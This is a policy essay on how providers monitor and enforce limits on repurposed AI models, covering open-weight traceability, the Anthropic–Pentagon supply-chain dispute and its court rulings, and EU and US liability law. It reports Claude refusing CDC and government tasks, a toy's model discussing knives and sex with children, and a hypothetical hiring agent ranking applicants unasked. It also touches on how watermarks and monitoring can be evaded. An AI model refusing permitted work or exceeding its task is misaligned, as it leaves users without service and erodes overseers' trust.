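Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) state in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once somebody downloads an open-weight model, its developer can't observe how people use it, trace misuse to its source or take the model back. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise focused on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models itself and so has little reason to exaggerate these limits.

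If the developer finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Users who have removed the refusal training can also share the altered copy with people who couldn't have made it themselves.

Developers can still follow some public traces. Mai and colleagues mention download counts on hosting platforms, the models people say they built on, and the sample pictures they upload. One study that Mai and colleagues cite used such traces to identify about 35,000 shared add-ons capable of producing non-consensual images of particular people. But users can falsify much of this information, and it disappears when they move to private forums or messaging services. Some developers ask for contact details before a download, which gives them a record of who took the model but no control over its use.

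Tse and colleagues suggest that developers could also learn from misuse of similar models through APIs and from warnings shared between companies. If API providers see a new kind of fraud, for example, people with downloaded models are probably trying it too. Knowing this can help a developer improve its next model, but it doesn't identify anyone misusing the current one.

Watermarks and fingerprints instead help trace a picture or a copied model to its source. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the output, such as slight changes to an image's pixels. A fingerprint is a distinctive feature of the model itself that can show that somebody made one model by altering another. Police who find a watermarked picture on a seized computer may be able to tell which model produced it, and perhaps whether the computer's owner made the picture or only downloaded it.

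Bengio and colleagues report that fairly simple editing can remove, forge or weaken watermarks, and Mai and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether a watermark built into a model survives fine-tuning. A watermark also helps only if someone outside sees the output. A sexual image often comes to light because its maker shares it, but a ranking of job applicants normally stays in the HR department, where outsiders wouldn't discover it even if its watermark were perfect.

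If the employer rents computers to run the downloaded model, the cloud company might notice the misuse. Goemans and colleagues consider whether cloud companies could watch for unusual amounts of computing, which might reveal a large search for software vulnerabilities. Ranking forty CVs takes so little computing that it wouldn't stand out. Reading the content would reveal more, but for customers who run their own models on rented machines, that might require advances in confidential computing, which protects data during processing.

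The developer's best opportunity to observe misuse comes before it publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues describe how GLM-5.3 went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group of users and an API, and only later to the public as a download. During the API stage, a developer can see how customers use a model and still change it. A few months of observation won't reveal every use, but once people can download the model, the developer can't see how they use their copies or change those copies.

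### What monitoring costs customers

A reviewer at a software vendor may have to watch a team's calls to find out whether the employer is illegally reading emotions from them. Employees whose manager had already analysed their faces would then also have their meetings viewed by a stranger. To check a suspected ranking of job applicants, the reviewer has to read the CVs of people who never dealt with the vendor and probably don't know that it has their details.

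Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers and found that many, especially in regulated industries, had difficulty using models with data retention. Some handle privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports or non-public financial information, and strict rules govern who may see them. These customers wanted their own trained staff to review any flagged activity. That protects the information, but it also means that a company suspected of misuse is in charge of investigating itself.

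Competition makes strict monitoring harder to sustain. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the two companies' approaches as competing for the same business customers. OpenAI previewed its zero-retention system in August 2026, two months after Anthropic introduced its retention rule, and Anthropic has since offered eligible customers a temporary exemption. A provider that monitors customers more closely than its rivals do risks losing lawful customers who value confidentiality, as well as any who want to hide misuse.

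One compromise is to keep and inspect logs only when an automated check detects a particular kind of misuse with very high confidence. Goemans and colleagues describe such a system for cloud companies, using the development of dangerous pathogens as an example, but they doubt that monitoring on the required scale would be legally and commercially viable. In hiring and emotion recognition, requiring such high confidence also means the check will miss most cases in which the text doesn't contain the fact that decides whether the use is banned or high-risk.

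Whether intrusive monitoring is justified depends on the harm. Scanning every image for child abuse is easier to defend than reading every HR department's files to look for candidate rankings that may be legal. For most high-risk uses, a clear warning when the user makes the request would probably prevent more violations than reading logs, without anyone having to see applicants' CVs.

### What better evidence would look like

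The most useful missing figures are error rates for specific uses. A provider may know how often its classifiers stop requests about weapons but not how often they detect emotion recognition in the workplace. A combined rate for all "misuse" or all channels would hide such differences.

Independent testers could measure how well a provider detects and stops repurposing, with the provider's consent. They could open several hundred accounts, using some to rank fictitious applicants or analyse actors' faces and others for similar but harmless work, such as comparing conference speakers. Nobody's real data would be at risk. The testers could then record which accounts the provider blocked, which it flagged later, how long it took and how many harmless accounts it wrongly flagged or blocked. They should repeat the test through the app, the API and a cloud reseller, and on accounts without data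 retention.

A detector must be tested on many harmless cases to show that its false-alarm rate is low enough. If it raises no false alarms in 300 harmless cases, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, if only one account in 1,000 is repurposing the model, more than nine flags in ten would be wrong, as in the calculation above. *SITO* sensibly accounts for this uncertainty by calculating a cautious estimate from the lowest plausible detection rate and the highest plausible false-alarm rate.

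Providers could also publish how many flags their reviewers rejected and how many suspensions they reversed on appeal. These numbers would reveal some false alarms but no missed cases. To estimate the missed cases, somebody has to check a random sample of accounts that the detector did not flag, and almost all of them will belong to innocent customers. A provider could ask customers to volunteer for these checks, but an employer that knows it is breaking the rules is unlikely to agree.

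## What has happened when providers enforced their policies

A provider that finds a banned use can warn the customer, close the account or do nothing, and outsiders rarely learn which it chose. The public evidence consists of surveys of what providers disclose, a few cases that made the news, and a long dispute between Anthropic and the US military.

### What providers disclose about enforcement

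In his 2024 survey of 30 developers, Klyman found that they rarely explained how they enforced their acceptable-use policies. Each developer decided for itself what counted as a violation. Customers could read the rules but usually couldn't find out whether anyone had lost access for breaking them.

Klyman also warned that strict enforcement can shut out researchers and limit beneficial uses. A researcher who tests whether a model will write a fraudulent email sends much the same requests as a fraudster, and may lose their account as a result.

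Only seven of the 30 policies explicitly prohibited surveillance, and only seven prohibited weapons, the uses that later caused the largest dispute. By comparison, 26 prohibited harassment or abuse. The published policy also may not be the one that applies, because developers often sell through cloud companies under custom contracts. Klyman found it unclear how far those contracts change the rules.

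*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. For the previous edition, several companies had explained how their usage policies work and how they enforce them. In 2025 the average score fell from 58 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

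Part of the fall may be due to changes in the 2025 edition, which used new indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But most of the companies that appeared in both editions also lost points. Mistral AI lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14.

The total score covers everything from training data to energy use, so it is a poor measure of openness about enforcement. The finding that companies were especially secretive about how customers use their models is more useful, because outsiders need usage data to judge enforcement. If a provider announced that it had closed 1,000 accounts for ranking job applicants without human review, outsiders could not tell whether 1,100 customers had been doing this, which would make enforcement excellent, or 100,000, which would make it negligible.

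Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about things like usage policies. The code may have led them to disclose more, or more open companies may have been more willing to sign it.

### Four cases in which a provider cut off a customer

| Customer | Use | Rule broken | Who exposed it | Time from exposure to action |
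|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, a start-up, January 2024 | A chatbot imitating a US presidential candidate | OpenAI's bans on political campaigning and on impersonation without consent | The *Washington Post* | About a day |
| Accounts linked to China, February 2025 | Building a tool to monitor protests | OpenAI's ban on unauthorised monitoring of people | OpenAI | Not public |
| An Israeli military unit, September 2025 | Storing Palestinians' phone calls | Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance of civilians | The *Guardian* and two partner publications | 50 days |
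| FoloToy, a toy maker, November 2025 | A talking teddy bear that discussed sex and knives | OpenAI's ban on endangering or sexualising children | The campaign group US PIRG | A few days at most |

OpenAI itself found the protest-monitoring tool. According to Hussain, who draws on OpenAI's threat report, the users had ChatGPT debug the tool's code and draft promotional material, which described passing the results to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests abroad. OpenAI closed the accounts, but its investigators believed that the tool ran on a version of Meta's open-weight Llama. If so, the users could keep running it without ChatGPT's coding help.

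Microsoft acted against an Israeli military intelligence unit after journalists had done much of the investigating. On 6 August 2025, the *Guardian* reported that the unit, Unit 8200, had been storing huge numbers of intercepted calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022. Microsoft said on 25 September that it had found evidence for parts of the report and had switched off some of the storage and AI services. It said it had relied on its own business records and not looked at the customer's content. By then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere. The case mainly concerned cloud storage, so it is only partly about the use of AI models.

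FoloToy built OpenAI's model into a bear for small children. In tests by US PIRG, the bear explained where to find knives and discussed sexual fetishes. OpenAI suspended FoloToy, which took its products off sale and began a safety review. By the end of November the bear was on sale again, apparently with OpenAI's models. Penalizing only FoloToy is defensible, because the company chose to put a general-purpose model in a toy. But OpenAI's model generated the replies, and OpenAI had evidently been supplying a children's product without making sure that its replies were suitable for children.

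Four cases can't show how often providers enforce their policies. The public knows about these cases because a journalist, a campaigner or the provider published them, and a provider that quietly suspends a customer has little reason to announce it. OpenAI reports regularly on operations linked to governments, so the public is more likely to learn about those than about the suspension of a recruitment company.

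The cases show that providers sometimes cut off paying organisations, even a military one. Publicity also seems to prompt enforcement. Outsiders exposed three of the four uses, and in two of those cases OpenAI acted within days, so the earlier delay came from OpenAI not knowing about the use or not checking for it. Losing access set back all four customers, but it clearly ended the use only for Delphi, which took its chatbot down.

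None of the four was an employer that ranked job applicants or analysed its employees' emotions. Providers may be ignoring such uses or dealing with them privately. Perhaps nobody outside the HR department has noticed them.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

In the best-documented dispute over a provider's policy, the customer, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), punished the provider. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed.

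American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic placed fewer restrictions on the Pentagon than on ordinary customers, allowing it, for example, to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But it still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could select and attack a target without a person deciding to.

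Anthropic had no way to police these two bans. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores a monitoring program gave them, and it couldn't change a model or switch it off once the Pentagon was running it. Anthropic could therefore see about as much of the Pentagon's use as a developer can see of how people use a model they've downloaded.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. The disagreement was mainly about who could rule those uses out.

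On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect government systems from sabotage. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

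Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. In early March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

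### The case for letting a supplier refuse

After training and testing Claude, Anthropic concluded that the model wasn't reliable enough to make lethal decisions. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from knowing how the models behave and fail, not from second-guessing military expertise. Even where the law permits autonomous weapons, a particular model may not recognise targets well, and the manufacturer is likely to know more about how well it does so than the buyer.

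The argument about surveillance, by contrast, concerns gaps in the law. An official might lawfully read one person's public posts or look up one address. With AI, the government could do this for millions of people and combine the results into profiles, which would once have taken far too many staff. Anthropic argued that existing law was not written with this in mind. If so, "all lawful uses" could include surveillance that no legislature considered.

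Anthropic's refusal also left the Pentagon free to buy elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon the day Hegseth's deadline expired. The case for a right to refuse would be weaker if Anthropic had been the only company able to supply a capable model, because refusing would then have amounted to a veto.

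### The case for leaving the limits to elected government

Voters can remove a president, Congress can ban a weapon or refuse to fund it, and courts can hear claims that surveillance is illegal, but none of them chose Anthropic's management. If a company can forbid a lawful military use because it considers the use wrong, it has some control over national defence without having to answer to the public. Other suppliers could do the same, and the military might end up with different rules for its satellites, software and vehicles.

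Contract terms can also be ambiguous in ways that matter in combat. For example, it isn't obvious how much a human has to do before a weapon stops being autonomous, and a military wouldn't want to settle that with a vendor's lawyers during an attack. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders suggested at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but a commander under fire might not have time to call.

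The Pentagon also worried about limits it couldn't see in the model. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training, so a future version might refuse a military task even if the contract allowed it. The government argued in court that Anthropic could secretly change a model in advance to reflect the company's moral and political judgments.

The democratic argument is strongest where the legislature has decided what the military may do. It is weaker where no law addresses a use, because the executive then largely decides for itself what is lawful, often in secret. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance mostly concerns uses that no law addresses. Its objection to autonomous weapons is about Claude's reliability, which the Pentagon could test itself.

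Anthropic could make the restrictions a condition of sale, and the Pentagon could decline to buy on those terms. The lawsuits were about whether the government could also punish the company or exclude it as a security risk.

### The ruling of 27 August for Anthropic

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August.

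Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the measures anyway. A Pentagon memo helped Anthropic's case because it cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown.

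The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin didn't accept this. The two bans had been in place for about two years, during which the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which would be strange if the government suspected Anthropic of sabotage.

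Lin also found that the designation didn't meet the requirements of the law behind it, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might switch off Claude during an operation, but dropped the claim when the evidence showed that it couldn't. The Pentagon then argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before using it, and the official record contained no explanation of why those tests would fail. The record also didn't include the less drastic measures Hegseth had considered, although the law required him to conclude that none was reasonably available.

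Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond before the measures took effect. She cancelled the designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She left the Pentagon free to end its contracts lawfully and choose another supplier. She rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

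The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, welcomed the ruling. But Guariglia (2026), writing for the group in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, noted that the ruling left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are protected speech. Lin protected Amodei's public criticism but not the two clauses in the policy. A company that refused the same demand without speaking publicly might therefore have a weaker First Amendment claim.

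### The ruling of 25 September for the Pentagon

The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which in April refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military purchases during a conflict.

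Two of the three judges upheld the designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law at issue, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of a 2018 act on the security of government supply chains. It covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt or manipulate how it works. The government therefore didn't have to show that Anthropic was an adversary.

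Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred using Claude in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

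Lin had described similar incidents as less serious. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix the problem. In the military incident, an Anthropic executive had talked to a software vendor and questioned the use of Claude. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and nothing in the evidence suggested that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation.

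The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found that the Pentagon had given Anthropic prompt notice and a fair chance to object. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority as saying that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

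Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported for MLex.

| Question | District court in California, August | Appeals court in Washington, September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law applied? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who has to pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
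| Was the procedure fair? | No | Yes |
| What happened to the designation? | The judge cancelled it | The court upheld it |

The courts split partly because the two laws use different definitions, so a company could be a risk under the second without being an adversary under the first. The definitions don't explain why the courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, since both were judging much the same events. The September ruling doesn't overturn Lin's, because appeals from her court go to a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit.

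The majority's weakest argument is that Claude is unpredictable. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, and Katsas said the model was still unpredictable. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If unpredictability were enough to justify the designation, the Pentagon would have to exclude Anthropic's competitors too. The better argument is that Anthropic deliberately builds in limits and refused to promise unrestricted use.

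That argument puts providers in an awkward position. Under the EU's new ban on sexual images, a provider can break the law by failing to build safeguards into its image generator, but in the American case, built-in restrictions helped justify excluding the provider. The products are very different, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. But a company that sells one model to both the public and an army may have to maintain separate versions, as Anthropic already does.

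### What has happened since

Together, the two rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but they don't allow the total boycott that Hegseth announced. During the California case, government lawyers had already conceded that the designation under § 3252 was much narrower than his announcement, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and could use it, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system.

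Contractors may avoid Claude anyway. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that uses Claude for both civilian and military projects might find it easier to drop the model than to prove that it kept the two apart. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, objects that the September ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain.

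Even a temporary designation cost Anthropic business. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for work with the US Food and Drug Administration. In forecasts made for a lawsuit, Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50% to 100% and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen in the meantime, although Lin's temporary order had by then blocked most of the measures.

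On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argued the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its interpretation when Congress's own words suggest that it had other threats in mind.

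In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to base a forecast on. The case was still open in November 2026, and for now the Pentagon can exclude a supplier that won't accept every lawful use.

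## Who pays when repurposing causes harm

A provider may prevent further harm by cutting off a customer, but that doesn't compensate the people the customer has already harmed. Fines don't compensate them either, because the money goes to public authorities. The AI Act gives injured people no right to damages, so a patient or job applicant who wants compensation has to rely on liability law.

Fault-based liability makes a company pay for harm it caused through carelessness or on purpose, while strict liability makes it pay even if it was careful. The EU has strict liability for defective products, though the injured person still has to show that the product was defective. Most other claims depend on the national law of the 27 member states.

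### Software under the Product Liability Directive

The EU's 1985 product liability rules left it unclear whether software was a product. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly includes software. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed that date from 9 December. An assistant launched in 2025 stays under the old rules until someone substantially modifies it, which can happen through a software update.

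The recitals, which appear in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), explain that software counts as a product even if customers only reach it through the cloud. They also treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Several companies in a supply chain can be liable for the same harm:

| Company | When it is liable | One defence it can try to prove |
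|---|---|---|
| Maker of the finished product | The product is defective, even if the fault lies in a component the maker built in | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time |
| Maker of a component | Its component is defective and made the product defective | The defect came from the product's design or the product maker's instructions |
| Company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control | The modified product is defective | The defect lies in a part that the modification didn't affect |

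If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. This could help people harmed by American or Chinese models.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional use. Only natural persons can claim, and neither a contract nor national law can cap what they receive.

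A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which under recital 31 includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". Under the same recital, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A written exclusion might therefore keep an assistant out of the AI Act's high-risk category without protecting its vendor from a product liability claim.

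The claimant has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the defendant refuses. It also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

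### A clinic that builds a triage tool

Suppose a clinic subscribes to a general chat assistant and gives it standing instructions to ask patients about their symptoms and sort cases by urgency. The clinic puts the tool on its website under its own name. A patient describes chest pain that spreads to his jaw, and the tool tells him to wait until Monday. He has a heart attack at home, and his losses come to EUR 300,000.

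The clinic may count as the manufacturer of the triage tool, since the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. Alternatively, a court might decide that the clinic substantially modified the vendor's assistant. If the assistant itself was defective, the clinic would be liable as the maker of a new product that contains it, but as a modifier it could escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it hadn't changed.

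The clinic may have neither developed nor modified a product, because writing instructions for a chat assistant may not count as either. Under the directive, product safety law first determines whether a modification is substantial. The AI Act's definition may not fit a general assistant, which usually hasn't had a conformity assessment. If it doesn't apply, a modification is substantial under the directive's own test if it changes the product's purpose in a way the manufacturer hadn't foreseen in its risk assessment and creates or increases a hazard. Turning a drafting assistant into a triage tool seems to meet both conditions, if giving it instructions counts as a modification.

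The vendor's liability depends on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Clinic | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant misread a clear description of chest pain | Probably liable as the maker of a new product, but not as a mere modifier | Liable if the assistant was defective |
| The clinic's instructions treated chest pain in younger patients as minor | Liable if it is a manufacturer or modifier, and perhaps under national fault law | Can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the clinic's design |
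| The vendor's latest update made the assistant worse at judging urgency | Same as in the first case | Can't escape by arguing that the defect arose after the launch |
| The tool correctly reported an emergency, but a nurse ignored it | Liable under national fault law if the nurse was careless | Not liable, because the tool worked |

A vendor that forbids medical use would argue that patients weren't entitled to expect safe triage from its assistant. The prohibition is relevant because courts consider how a manufacturer presents its product, but the vendor could hardly call medical questions unforeseeable when people so often ask chat assistants about symptoms. Recital 46 gives it a better argument. Beyond a product's intended and ordinary uses, the recital treats only "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour" as foreseeable use. If the clinic broke medical device law by using an unapproved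 tool, the vendor could argue that this use was predictable but unlawful.

The vendor could also argue that bad advice is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice, applying the old rules, held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. Unlike a newspaper, a triage tool questions a patient and works out an answer for him, and the new directive's recitals describe AI systems as products. The patient probably has the stronger case, but no court has settled the point under the new directive.

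He would be wise to sue both companies. The directive's disclosure rule applies to defendants, so if he sues only the clinic, he can't use it to get the vendor's records. He should also act quickly, because the vendor may delete its logs after 30 days. The AI Act's high-risk rules won't help him prove a defect yet, because they don't cover emergency triage systems until December 2027.

If both companies are liable, the patient can recover the full EUR 300,000 from either one, and that company can then seek a contribution or an indemnity from the other. The vendor of a defective assistant has to pay him in full even if the clinic was also careless and isn't liable under the directive.

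### A rejected applicant has a different claim

The directive is much less useful to a job applicant excluded by a biased ranking. Under Recital 24, discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses should not trigger liability by themselves. The applicant's lost salary is purely financial because it doesn't follow from an injury or damaged property. If the rejection caused a medically recognised depression, the directive would cover that type of harm. But the applicant would still have to show that the assistant lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court might not regard fair ranking as a matter of safety.

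The applicant's best claim is usually against the employer under anti-discrimination law. Once the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, EU law requires the employer to prove that there was none. The applicant doesn't need to prove intent. Data protection law also allows compensation, including for distress, if the employer or vendor caused harm by mishandling personal data.

The applicant would find it harder to get compensation from the vendor, because the vendor didn't make the hiring decision and has no contract with the applicant. Under national law, the applicant would generally have to show that the vendor was at fault, for example because it knew the assistant was biased against older applicants and kept promoting it for hiring.

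A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have made such claims easier. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) describes its two main tools. People who suspected that a high-risk system had harmed them could have demanded evidence from its provider, and courts would have presumed a causal link between the provider's fault and the harmful output.

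In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National fault law therefore still governs most claims that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. An applicant may have to prove that the vendor was careless, that the carelessness affected the ranking and that a fair ranking would have led to a job offer. Countries differ in how much they help the applicant prove this. In some, breaking a law that protects individuals can itself support a claim for damages, but it isn't settled which of the AI Act's duties would count.

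The presumption in the withdrawn proposal would have helped the applicant link the vendor's mistake to the ranking, a connection that outsiders can hardly see. The applicant would still have needed to show fault, and a vendor that had carefully excluded hiring as a use might not have been at fault.

### Colorado, California and Texas

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters made from 1 January 2027. It doesn't create a new right to sue, but in lawsuits under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, it divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to each one's share.

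A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Under this rule, Birch, which showed recruiters ranking CVs on its website, could have to pay part of an applicant's damages. Cedar, which excluded hiring uses in all its materials, would pay nothing, even if it knew that many customers ignored the exclusion.

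Colorado also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. A developer can still rely on such a term if it did not intend the customer's use and met its documentation duties. Cedar could therefore keep its indemnity, while Birch would lose it.

The law excludes certain chat tools if their acceptable-use policy forbids using the output in important decisions, which is close to the exemption that the EU's Council wanted in 2022. But the exclusion doesn't apply if the tool is "configured, or intended by a person" for such decisions. "A person" could include an employer, so one that deliberately sets up a chat tool to rank applicants may bring it back under the law.

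The law's future is uncertain because Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the 2024 version. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce that law or any replacement until two weeks after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. In October 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still on hold. Later that month, business groups asked the attorney general to reconsider the draft rules, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The agreement binds the attorney general, so on its face it doesn't stop rejected applicants from suing.

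Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author linked the rule to cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming themselves.

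Under the California rule, neither the employer nor the vendor could argue that the recruitment agent had acted alone when it ranked applicants without being asked. Singhal gives a reason for such a rule, arguing that people who say a model "went rogue" are blaming the machine for a gap in human judgment. But the rule doesn't decide which company should pay. The vendor can still argue that it couldn't foresee the use or that the employer was more at fault, and the applicant still needs a valid claim.

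Texas is more favourable to companies. Its AI law, which also took effect on 1 January 2026, bans intentional discrimination, but a discriminatory effect alone doesn't prove a violation, as Law360's *Unique Aspects Of Texas' Approach To AI Regulation* explains. An employer that trusts a biased ranking therefore wouldn't break this law. A company also isn't responsible if somebody else uses its AI in a banned way, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*. The attorney general enforces the law and must first give a company 60 days to fix the problem. An applicant who wants compensation has to use other state or federal laws.

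### Two early court rulings

American courts have begun to consider whether a technology company can be liable for harm caused by a customer's or partner's product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She also sued Google, alleging that it had helped integrate its models into the app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed, including the claim that Google had made a defective component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether Google was liable.

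*Mobley v. Workday* is closer to the employer's case. Derek Mobley says hiring software from Workday screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim.

Both rulings came early in the proceedings, when judges assume the plaintiff's main allegations are true. They also involve companies more closely connected to the final use than many model providers are. Workday sells its software for hiring, and Google had allegedly taken part in building the app. A vendor that only supplied a general assistant and barred its use for hiring would be in a better position than either.

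### Making the cheapest avoider pay

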